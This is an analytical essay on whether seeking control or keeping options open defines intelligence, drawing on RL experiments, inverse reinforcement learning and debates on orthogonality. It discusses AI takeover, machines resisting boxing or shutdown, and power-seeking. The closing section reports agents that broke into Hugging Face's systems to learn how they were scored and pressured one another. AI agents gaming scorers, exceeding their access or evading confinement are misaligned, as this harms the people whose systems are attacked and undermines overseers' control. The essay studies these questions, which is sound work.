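Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training favoured this goal because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests, and because collecting keys led to high reward when chests were plentiful. They compare this to evolution, which favoured having many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also point out that an agent with limited experience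 or computing power often does better on the original measure by pursuing a simpler substitute.

The researchers acknowledge that other goals might explain the behaviour in their experiments. In one, they trained an agent to fetch a coin that was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right, they let it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which suggests that it was just moving right.

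*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) precisely defines which situations can separate two goals in this way. It calls the intended goal the true goal and the possible substitute the proxy goal. A level of a game is "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. Any other level is "distinguishing" and can reveal an agent that pursues the proxy at the expense of the true goal. In the paper's version of the keys-and-chests experiment, levels with 3 keys and 10 chests were roughly non-distinguishing, while most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests were distinguishing.

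With ordinary training, agents continued to put too much effort into collecting keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. This can happen because rare failures barely lower the average score. An agent that gets the best possible score of 1 on 99% of levels and 0 on the other 1% averages only 0.01 below the maximum, so training that comes within 0.01 of the maximum might never correct its goal.

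Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training agents more often on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. Their most advanced version worked in all three games, even when distinguishing levels were very rare, but it needed the best possible score for each level. When it used an estimate of that score in the key game, it did worse than ordinary training.

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may acquire an intrinsic goal of collecting keys, but doubts that a system trained on a vast range of human text would do the same. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it replied that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive. This shows that the model could explain the difference between a means and an end in this game, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do while playing. Broader training should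 help if it includes enough situations where extra keys are useless, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results suggest that a few such situations may not be enough.

### Patience and uncertain tastes

A very patient agent can look as if it wants options for their own sake. Suppose an agent at the junction can take B now, which is worth 0.8. If it stays, there is a 1% chance at each step that a new outcome worth 1 will become available. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, waiting for the new outcome is worth about 0.91, so the agent should stay, and will wait 100 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth only about 0.50, so the agent should take B at once. An observer who left after 50 steps might wrongly conclude that the patient agent would never use its options.

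Uncertainty about one's own future goals is harder to rule out. In Kreps's theory of menus, a customer values extra dishes because she doesn't know what mood she will be in tomorrow. Another customer might know exactly what she will eat but value having each dish on the menu for its own sake, at 0.1 per dish. Kreps's formula fits her too if we add an imaginary mood for each dish, in which that dish contributes 0.1 to the menu's value and the others contribute nothing.

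The two customers could therefore rank every menu the same way for different reasons. To tell them apart, we would have to see what they order. Over many dinners, the uncertain customer would sometimes order the unusual dishes, while the other would always order the same one. If the unusual moods are very rare, it could take a long time to see the difference.

### When different goals produce the same behaviour

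Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) call "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, everything it does is optimal, including staying at the junction forever.

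Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of evidence about it the same. One of these changes is potential shaping, which adds an extra term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

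Here $R_1$ is the original reward function, $R_2$ is the new one, $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state and assigns zero to states that end the process.

Suppose $\Phi$ is 1 at the junction and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent gets a bonus of 0.9 for entering the junction and loses 1 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, the loss is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the bonus exactly. If it stays, it loses 0.1 at each step, which cancels the bonus over time. The new reward function seems to reward the agent for having options, but the same behaviour is optimal under both the new function and the old one. No behavioural test could therefore tell them apart, and the difference doesn't seem to matter to the dispute about means and ends.

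An agent that always takes the best action shows which action it prefers but not by how much. We can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes, provided we know how it makes them. In one common model, an agent might choose the better of two actions 88% of the time if it is better by 0.2, and 95% of the time if it is better by 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if this model is right and we have unlimited data, we can determine the agent's reward except for potential shaping and for moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

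This second ambiguity can matter a great deal when the effects of actions change. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to C or D. An agent that gets 0.5 from each will behave like one that gets 1 from C and 0 from D, because the action is worth 0.5 on average to both. If the action starts leading to D every time, it will still be worth 0.5 to the first agent but nothing to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, after such a change, we may be unable to infer anything from the earlier behaviour about how much the agent values the affected actions. We have to observe the agent in the new situation to find out.

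In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's goal. Representational ambiguity, such as measuring rewards on a different scale, is unavoidable. Experimental ambiguity arises when two goals would lead to different behaviour in some situation that we haven't yet observed. They show that we can remove this second kind by observing the agent in a small number of well-chosen environments. One way to choose such environments is to change the deadline, price or usefulness of options.

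*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to identify its reward function, up to an added constant, if the discount rates or the effects of actions differ in the right way. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. An observer who uses this method has therefore already assumed that the agent values variety, which is one of the drives under dispute.

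In a single choice, an agent that values variety can behave exactly like one that makes mistakes. But they behave differently in the original tree, even if all four outcomes are worth the same. Without discounting, the agent that makes mistakes goes left or right with equal probability. The agent that values variety goes right 75% of the time, because it can vary its choice again at the junction. An observer who assumed that the second agent was also making mistakes would wrongly infer that it liked something about the right-hand side.

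*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that little research has examined how far a wrong model of behaviour can distort such inferences, and analyses the problem alongside the ambiguity of rewards. In this case, we can check the observer's inference by closing off two of the three outcomes on the right. The agent that values variety will then go right only half the time, while an agent that makes mistakes but likes the junction itself will still go right 75% of the time.

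## The reply that the drive comes first and ordinary goals derive from it

Few defenders of drive-based definitions deny that people want to win games, earn money and raise children. But some think the drive to keep options open comes first, and that ordinary goals either serve it or grow out of it. If so, the critics who accuse these definitions of mistaking a means for an end are making that mistake themselves.

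### Goals as tunnels

In his TEDx talk, Wissner-Gross explained how an agent that only maximizes its freedom of action could come to pursue particular goals. A traveller enters a tunnel because many places lie beyond it, even though there is only one way to go inside. An investor ties up money for years to have more later. In the same way, he said, a player tries to win at chess for what she can then accomplish outside the game. He also suggested that the urge to take control of possible futures is more fundamental than intelligence, and that general intelligence may emerge from it.

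The tunnel argument works in simple cases. Suppose an agent that seeks only variety, measured as path entropy, is in a room where it can do either of two things at each step. If it leaves by a tunnel, it can only walk forward for three steps, and then it reaches a city where it can do any of eight things at each step. With all paths equally likely, each step adds 1 bit of path entropy in the room, none in the tunnel and 3 bits in the city. An agent that looks four steps ahead stays in the room, because staying yields 4 bits and leaving yields 3. An agent that looks five steps ahead takes the tunnel, because leaving yields 6 bits and staying yields 5. An observer would say that the second agent's goal was to reach the city, although its only motive was variety.

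But this derives only those goals that lead to more options. Suppose someone secretly offers the chess player a million dollars to lose. Losing would then open more options than winning, so a player who wanted to win only as a way to get more options would take the money, at least if nobody would find out. Many players would refuse, and we wouldn't think them less intelligent for it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues base the maximum occupancy principle on this inversion, treating food and survival only as means to varied behaviour. They argue in part that the usual candidates for a final goal look wrong. Few of us would agree that living things aim only at money or food, and we tend to see people who pursue either one obsessively as unwell. They also object that designers choose rewards arbitrarily. A designer could reward a robot vacuum cleaner for the weight or volume of the dust it collects,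 its energy efficiency or some mixture of these.

They are right about money and food, but both are mostly means, so it isn't surprising that neither makes a good final goal. Friendship, knowledge and the welfare of one's children are better candidates, and the argument doesn't address them. Their view also still requires an arbitrary choice, since someone has to decide what counts as an action or a state and how much weight each kind of variety gets.

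The wish to survive, and any goal derived from it, also depends on how the theorist chooses to measure variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider an alternative that compares an agent's choices with a default policy instead of measuring their entropy. If the default treats all available actions alike, the agent's score at each step is the entropy of its choice minus the greatest entropy that choice could have. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits, and an agent with only one action available scores 0 − 0 = 0. As they point out, an agent scored this way doesn't prefer states with more actions. It follows that, if only the variety of actions counts, it has no reason to avoid death either. They reject this version because it works against the aim of occupying path space, which is reasonable for anyone who already accepts that aim.

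### Giving up every later option

Imagine an engineer on a ship sinking at night. The lights and the machinery that lowers the lifeboats will keep working for another twenty minutes if somebody stays below to tend a generator, but whoever stays will drown. She works out which circuits to cut so that the generator can carry the load, sends her crew up, and stays at her post, where she dies after the last boat gets away.

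The engineer's death ends all further variety, so her options never widen again. Mylonas lists avoiding such states among the behaviours that the maximum occupancy principle produces. Yet the engineer forecast correctly, solved a hard problem under pressure and achieved exactly what she set out to do.

Suppose that escaping would give a maximum occupancy agent in her place two safe actions at every later step, that only the variety of its actions counts, and that the discount rate is 0.9. Living is then worth 10 bits and dying is worth none. The best policy makes the probability of each action proportional to 2 to the power of the discounted value of what follows, which is 9 bits for escaping and 0 for staying. The agent therefore escapes about 512 times in 513 and stays below the other time. It stays only for the sake of variety, and would do so equally often with 200 passengers on board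 or none.

A defender could also count the passengers' futures. The theory allows this if the agent values the variety of states as well and the passengers are part of the state, like the pet behind the fence in the earlier simulation. If each of the 200 passengers adds 1 bit of unpredictability per step, and the agent gives this the same weight as the unpredictability of its own actions, saving them is worth 2,000 bits and the agent will almost certainly stay. But it would also stay for 200 machines that tossed coins, so its reason for the sacrifice has nothing to do with the engineer's.

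The defender could instead say that intelligent people sometimes do unintelligent things and that this was one of them. But it is hard to see what her mistake was. A colleague who ran for the first boat without thinking would have kept far more options open while using much less intelligence. Some people may think she should have saved herself, but that is a criticism of what she wanted, like Parfit's criticism of the man who ignores his pains on Tuesdays.

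So the act need not be unintelligent. This refutes a definition of intelligence as keeping options open, because a definition has to cover rare cases too. A rough generalization about what intelligent agents usually do could still be true, since very few people ever face such a choice.

### Land on purposes that nature produces

The philosopher Nick Land also gives the drives priority, but his argument concerns where goals come from. In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), he observes that even people who accept the orthogonality thesis admit that almost any final goal requires the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. He then claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes", because "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an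 instrumental value." Hypertrophy is overgrowth, so he means that every final goal began as a means and outgrew its original use.

Pollack thinks the second sentence may be true if nature is all there is. Loyalty, honour and love would then be adaptations that helped our ancestors spread their genes. But he replies that in a universe without purposes, he would be free to choose his own goals, such as loving his neighbour. He sides with human priorities, which Land dismisses as "monkey business".

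Land's two sentences are also hard to reconcile. If loyalty began as a means and became a terminal value, it is now a real purpose, and it isn't on Omohundro's list. Overgrowth would produce many different ends because it starts from many different useful things. A taste for sugar and a parent's love for a child both helped our ancestors, but neither is a wish for resources or efficiency in general.

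In another post, "Will-to-Think", Land argues that we can't coherently rank anything above intelligence. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing the pill is self-defeating, because it means trusting something else more than intelligence as a guide to doing right. But a person can rely on reasoning without wanting as much of it as possible regardless of what else they might lose. Someone may trust a map to get them home and still refuse a better map if taking it might make them forget where they live. Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or spend a few years thinking about which of his values he would be willing to lose.

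### The argument from competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, develops Land's idea into a claim about which agents will survive. The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, including a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. It disputes only the expectation that an intelligence that reflects on itself and keeps improving will stay attached to some crude goal it picked up in training.

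1. An agent has to represent its goal in concepts, and its concepts change as it learns. "Paperclip" is a human-sized notion, and an agent with a much deeper physics would have to keep translating it.
2. The translation has a cost. So does resisting changes to its own motives that would make the agent more adaptable.
3. In a long competition, agents that bear these costs tend to lose to agents that pursue intelligence and capability directly.
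4. Intelligence helps in every environment, whereas a claw or a shell helps only in some. What begins as a means under selection therefore hardens into an end, and intelligence is the means that improves all the others.

The author concludes that competition favours agents whose goals themselves involve intelligence, open options and a better model of the world. An obvious reply, which the author anticipates, is that a paperclip maximizer can do science and hoard computing power now and make its paperclips later. The author grants this but says it doesn't settle which motives will survive reflection and competition.

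Selection acts on what agents do, so it can favour one motive over another only if the motives lead to different behaviour. Suppose two machines reinvest everything they have and grow by 10% a round, one because it values capability for its own sake and the other because it wants to make paperclips later. Selection favours neither. If translating its goal into a drive for capability slows the second machine to 9%, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after 100 rounds and more than 9,000 times as large after 1,000. Even a small slowdown would therefore matter in a long race. But a machine that values knowledge for its own sake may also be slowed, because it spends resources learning things it can never use. If its growth falls to 8%, it loses to the second machine. The essay doesn't estimate either slowdown, so the third premise is plausible for some environments but unproven in general.

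The motives also lead to different behaviour once the second machine starts making paperclips, because it then has less to reinvest. Selection then clearly favours the machine that keeps reinvesting everything. Similarly, a family that saves every penny for generations will probably end up richer than one that buys a nice house and sends its children to university. That doesn't show that the savers are better at managing money, because the two families wanted different things from it.

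The author offers human history as weak evidence. Evolution gave us a tendency to explore the next valley, and with enough intelligence this became a wish to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Our goals do seem to have broadened in this way, but they have also spread in many directions. The essay's examples include "people ruining their lives over chess", who have given up most of their options for a single end.

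The author regards early victory by a single agent as the decisive issue, because a machine with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, might gain total control before competition could eliminate it. The author replies that such a machine would still have to think continually to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. That seems right, but the machine could do all this thinking for the sake of making paperclips, so the need for it gives the machine no reason to abandon that goal.

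### What would count against the essay, and what commenters said

The essay lists five findings that would count against its view.

- As models become more capable, they perfectly preserve their literal training targets even when their concepts change a great deal.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with and don't drift towards a general expansion of options.
- In complex environments, agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.
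- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or in AI systems.
- A single agent secures a crude goal permanently before selection can act on it.

These are fair tests, especially the second, because it concerns what happens to a goal and not just whether the agent gathers resources. The essay's positive prediction is less useful. It predicts that the winners will devote more and more of their behaviour to improving their intelligence, because whatever else they want depends on it. But Omohundro and Bostrom would expect the same of an agent that values intelligence purely as a means.

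One commenter said that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that vast numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might outcompete very intelligent ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. This commenter added that once there are no new resources left to discover, the winners might be machines just clever enough to spread through space and consume what is there. Someone replied that on Earth the species that thinks the most has taken control of the most resources.

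Selection has produced both humans, who have benefited enormously from intelligence, and the adult sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain. So whether selection favours more intelligence depends on what an organism gains from it. If selection favours intelligence only when it is useful enough, then intelligence is like other means under selection, which counts against treating it as the end towards which selection tends.

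Other commenters thought the essay had misunderstood the thesis in its title. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states in its strong form that an intelligent agent pursuing a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. One commenter read even this as a claim about what a skilled designer could build from scratch, and considered it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly distinguishes the claim that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the claim that all combinations are about equally likely. The essay accepts the first claim and disputes the second, so it could be entirely right about competition without contradicting Bostrom or Armstrong.

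The goal of "more intelligence" is also underspecified. A commenter pointed out that an agent can become more intelligent in endlessly many ways, for example by studying one branch of mathematics or another. Even if all agents wanted only to be more intelligent, they might still want quite different futures.

The essay draws support from Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", which falls between Bostrom's position and Land's. Taylor argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by it. People who learn more physics or think harder about ethics often end up wanting different things. But she doesn't expect all intelligent agents to converge on the same values, because even idealized models of rational agents leave some beliefs and preferences open. If she is right, goals can't be cleanly separated from ability, which counts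 against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. But it doesn't follow that every other goal derives from a single drive.

### Agents with limited foresight

The best case for building in a drive comes from agents that can't plan very far. The computer scientists Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate two things that designers usually treat as one. The first is fitness, the measure by which the designer judges the agent's whole life. The second is reward, the signal from which the agent learns. They then look for the reward function that leads to the greatest fitness:

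$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

- $R$ is a reward function that the designer could give the agent, and $R^{*}$ is the best one.
- $\mu$ is an environment, drawn from those the agent might face.
- $h$ is the history that results when an agent with reward $R$ lives in that environment.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history.

An agent that planned perfectly would achieve the most fitness possible if its reward were fitness itself, but a limited agent may do better with a different reward.

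Singh and colleagues simulated an animal living in a small grid with two boxes that it could learn to open. Its fitness depended on how much it ate. In one version of the experiment, the boxes were empty for the first half of the animal's life and contained food during the second half. Of the many reward functions they tried, the best ones rewarded the animal for opening boxes as well as for eating. An animal with such a reward practised on the empty boxes and could feed itself as soon as the food appeared. An animal rewarded only for eating had no reason to practise, so it lost eating time later while it learned to open the boxes.

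A drive to explore can help an animal reach food much sooner. Suppose an animal starts at one end of a row of ten cells, with food at the other end, and can only look two steps ahead. If it cares only about food, it wanders at random until it is two cells away, which takes 49 steps on average, and then needs two more. If it also likes entering cells it hasn't visited before, it walks straight to the food in nine steps. An animal that could look nine steps ahead would also take nine steps, without any liking for new cells.

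This is a serious reply to part of the conflation charge. The animal that likes new cells wants to visit them for their own sake, even though its designer gave it this motive only as a means to food, so a theorist would be right to call exploration one of its final goals. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a similar point about evolution. It treats fitness as a measure of organisms together with their values, some of which lead to more fitness than others. It suggests that moral reasoning might have spread because minds with limited powers can use it as a convenient proxy for fitness, even though it doesn't aim at fitness.

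But the best reward depends on the agent's limits and its surroundings. In the row of cells, the liking for new cells was useful only because the animal was too short-sighted to see the whole row. In Burda and colleagues' maze, curiosity became much less useful after the researchers added a television. An agent with more foresight may also have less need for the drive to explore, which is awkward if intelligence is defined as having that drive.

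### Mill on money

People can also acquire such goals during their own lives. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observes that people at first want money only for what it will buy. Yet many come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desire to spend it fades. Mill thought the same happens with power and fame, and he used these examples to explain how people can come to love virtue for its own sake. Something they first wanted as a means to happiness becomes part of their happiness.

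The miser with the savings account may have begun just like the woman who saves for a house or a hospital bill. If so, critics can't assume that he wants money only as a means just because money is useful. Similarly, a student who has spent years choosing courses that keep every career open may come to enjoy having options and dread choosing among them.

Mill's account explains how the miser came to want money for its own sake. It doesn't imply that everybody shares this goal, or that people who spend their money misunderstand what money is. A person who learned to love options through the same process would have an unusual goal, but she wouldn't necessarily be more intelligent than her friends.

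### Why a drive is common and what intelligence is

These arguments give good reasons to expect many agents to have drives towards exploration, control and open options. Evolution can favour such a drive, a designer can build it in to make up for poor planning, and a person can acquire it through habit. In all these cases the drive may be a final goal, so it would be a mistake to insist that agents only ever want options as a means.

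None of this makes the drive part of what intelligence is. Hollow bones help keep many birds light, which explains why such bones are common among flying animals. But bats fly well without them, so hollow bones aren't part of what it means to be able to fly. To include a drive in the definition of intelligence, a theorist would have to show that nothing without the drive could be intelligent, however well it predicted, planned and reached its goals.

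Singh and colleagues' method can't show this, because it judges every drive by a separate measure of how well the agent does. The argument from competition can't show it either. Its author accepts that "a genius paperclip maximizer mathematically exists". A machine that could be a genius without valuing intelligence or open options for their own sake would be a counterexample to the definition, even if it never won a contest.

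## What each reading predicts about advanced AI

If a drive for control is what makes a system intelligent, every highly intelligent machine will have that drive. If control is only a useful means, a machine will seek it when it is worth the effort. Wissner-Gross has argued for the first view and has drawn nearly opposite forecasts from it.

### Takeover and benevolence

In his 2013 interview with io9, Wissner-Gross suggested that an AI's effort to take control might come before its intelligence. He was disputing the usual story, in which engineers build a brilliant machine that then decides to take over the world. He also said that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning they would resist being confined to a computer cut off from the outside world. He thought one could even redefine artificial general intelligence as the result of a process that tries to avoid being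 boxed.

His evidence included an early version of the balancing simulation, in which an agent on a pogo stick could break the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular way. He compared this to an AI escaping from its box. But a program rewarded for jumping high might have found the same fault, so the incident is weak evidence of a drive for freedom.

He also thought it conceivable that an AI that keeps rewriting itself would settle on maximizing its future possibilities and then only get better at it. But the same could be true of many other goals, including the one Omohundro gave his chess robot.

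In *Engines Of Freedom*, a later essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross was much more hopeful. He expected freedom-seeking machines to have great empathy for people, because understanding our feelings would help them reach goals that require our cooperation. He called destructive behaviour "highly unintelligent" because it tends to be hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action.

The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could escape from its box and then behave well. Wissner-Gross also told io9 that he had no universal answer yet on whether such machines would be friendly, and that they would cooperate when cooperation opened up more futures than competition. But a machine that controlled all possible futures would leave people very little control over their own futures.

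The reasons for optimism are also weak. A con artist understands his victims' feelings very well and still cheats them. And an act that is hard to reverse doesn't always reduce freedom. Eradicating smallpox was meant to be permanent, and it left people freer. A machine that permanently locked everyone else out of the world's power stations might itself have more options afterwards.

Wissner-Gross also argues that even the most selfish machine has a reason to treat people well. A machine that does so, he says, can rationally think it more likely that it lives in a universe where higher intelligences will treat it well. This requires the machine to treat its own conduct as evidence about how others behave, much as Gallow's agent treated its choice as evidence of what the predictor had done. The argument would not persuade a machine that considered only the effects of its actions, unless it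 thought that someone more powerful was watching.

### Whose freedom, and for how long

We can't predict what a freedom-maximizing machine will do without knowing whose freedom it maximizes and how far ahead it looks, and the definition specifies neither. In his TEDx talk (transcript on Amara), Wissner-Gross said only that intelligence keeps options open "up to some future time horizon, tau".

Imagine a machine that shares a power station with a town and can do any of four things each day, which gives it 2 bits of path entropy per day. If it seizes the station, it will be fully occupied for three days and then able to do any of sixteen things a day. If it strips the station for parts, it can do any of eight things a day for two days, then runs out of power and can do nothing. The townspeople can do any of eight things a day if the machine shares the station, and either of two if it doesn't.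 For simplicity, all these possibilities are equally likely and the machine's actions are independent of the town's.

| Total path entropy, in bits | Machine, 2 days | Machine, 5 days | Machine, 10 days | Town, 10 days | Both, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the station | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Seize it | 0 | 8 | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| Strip it for parts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

A machine that counts only its own freedom will strip the station if it looks two days ahead, share it if it looks five days ahead, and seize it at ten. So Wissner-Gross is right that looking further ahead can make a machine less destructive, but it can also lead the machine to take over if it looks far enough.

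Counting the town's freedom as well makes sharing the best choice over ten days. This would match the original simulations, where Wissner-Gross and Freer measured the variety of paths over every part of the system. But it doesn't reliably protect the town. If three such machines used the station, each with the same options as before, seizing would score higher than sharing, with 94 bits in total compared with 90.

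In the Edge essay, Wissner-Gross proposes that, for safety, we consider designing machines to maximize humanity's freedom instead of their own. In the table, such a machine would share the station. But this proposal treats freedom as a goal that designers choose and intelligence as the ability to achieve it, and designers could just as easily choose a different goal. If a defender replies that intelligence means maximizing the freedom of someone or something, the definition doesn't tell us what a machine will do until somebody specifies whose freedom. People also don't always want more freedom. Many choose to marry, for example, even though marriage limits their options, and a machine that maximized our options might have a reason to discourage it.

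### Control as a means

If control is a means, whether a machine should seek it depends on the drawbacks, the constraints and the alternatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore does not treat power-seeking as inevitable, though it accepts that seeking power can be the best course for a system that does not value power for its own sake.

For example, a system might be working through a queue of tasks, completing each one with a probability of 90%. Access to more computers would raise this to 94%, but getting access would take as long as one task. With $n$ tasks left, the system can expect to complete $0.9n$ without the extra access and $0.94(n-1)$ with it. Access is therefore worth getting only if at least 24 tasks remain, or at least 48 if getting it takes as long as two tasks. If the tasks are so simple that more computers wouldn't help, access is never worth the delay.

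A system that valued access for its own sake, and as much as one completed task, would seek access even with only one task left, because a guaranteed value of 1 is better than a 90% chance of 1.

If control is a means, a highly capable system may have little reason to seek it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses "oracles", systems that might answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals of their own. It also discusses "myopic" systems, which don't plan far ahead and so could in principle avoid seeking resources or their own survival, at least to some degree. The paper describes its treatment of both possibilities as superficial.

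Nobody has to build such systems just because they are possible, but *From AGI to ASI* points to the economic pressure to reduce human oversight, which favours machines that act on their own. Tarsney also thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agent-like AI systems. A system with an ambitious goal, years to pursue it and easy ways to gain control could have a strong reason to seek a great deal of control. Thorstad would add that an agent won't always pursue a useful means, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

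### Control as part of the definition

If seeking control is part of the definition of intelligence, an oracle that never tried to leave its box would not be intelligent, even if it cured diseases and proved theorems no one else could. The definition doesn't rule out such a machine, so it is of little use for predicting how a particular machine will behave. Someone who sees a machine solve very hard problems would still have to find out whether it seeks control before calling it intelligent in this sense.

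### What designers should expect

Designers who regard control as a means should expect a system to seek less control when control is less useful to it. They should also expect the behaviour to return in a new situation where control is useful again, so good conduct on short, easy tasks is weak evidence of good conduct on long, hard ones. They probably won't want to eliminate control-seeking entirely, since a delivery robot that never charged its battery would be useless. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats instrumental goals as structural features to manage rather than failures to eliminate. That seems sensible for charging a battery, but designers may reasonably want to eliminate some instrumental goals, such as resisting shutdown.

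Designers who define intelligence as the drive to seek control will expect a system to become less intelligent whenever they weaken that drive, though it may do its work just as well. The system with the queue does better without more computers when it has ten tasks left, but with 100 left, preventing it from getting them means it completes about three fewer tasks. How much a limit on control-seeking reduces ability therefore depends on the work, and we can't learn it from a definition.

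Wissner-Gross's Edge essay suggests that stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, may develop into a central ability to cut AIs off from the outside world. But if intelligent machines are by nature opposed to confinement, as his definition implies, they will have a reason to disable that ability. If keeping options open is only a means to other goals, they may still have such a reason, but that depends on what they are trying to do and what they would lose by resisting.

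Training can also lead a system to seek control as a final goal, as it apparently led Langosco and colleagues' agent to seek keys. Such a system would keep seeking control even if control were no longer useful for anything else. So Hayashi and Takahashi are right that designers need to know whether a system seeks power as a means, as an end or as both, even though their argument that an ideal agent seeks it as an end fails. But designers can't infer from this how dangerous the system is. A burglar who needs money for medicine may take just as much as one who enjoys burglary, but he is more likely to stop if someone gives him the medicine.

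### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the automated program that graded the tasks. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended and were looking for another way to pass.

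METR had an AI system classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

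The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents. If this is accurate, most of them wanted information and access to do something else, as the means reading would predict. The case also shows that behaviour alone can be misleading, since someone who saw only hundreds of agents breaking into a company's computers might have concluded that they wanted power for its own sake.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks, or to end their runs early, so that other agents could learn more about the scorer. Their willingness to give up their own options is hard to explain if each agent wanted above all to keep those options open. But many of these agents already believed they could no longer pass, so their remaining options had little value to them, and other agents had sometimes pressured them.

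The figures are much weaker evidence about the other motives. Two-thirds of the agents showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. The table doesn't show whether they wanted access as a means to something not yet decided, as the woman with the savings account wants money, or partly for its own sake.

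An agent's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal why it acted. METR did not check the sorting in detail, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). The records also came from agents that had taken part in the unauthorized communication that led to the attack, so they don't allow a comparison with agents that had solvable tasks.

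A better test would have been to tell the agents how the scorer worked. Agents that wanted this information only to pass would then have had no reason to keep looking for it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR couldn't run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

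Even that test would not have shown whether a passing score was itself a final goal, because training that rewards passing could produce a system that wants to pass for its own sake or one that wants to pass as a means to something else. Before the August report, METR had called for investigations into which motives drive such misbehaviour and how they arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The terms METR agreed with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but not how that reasoning arose from training.
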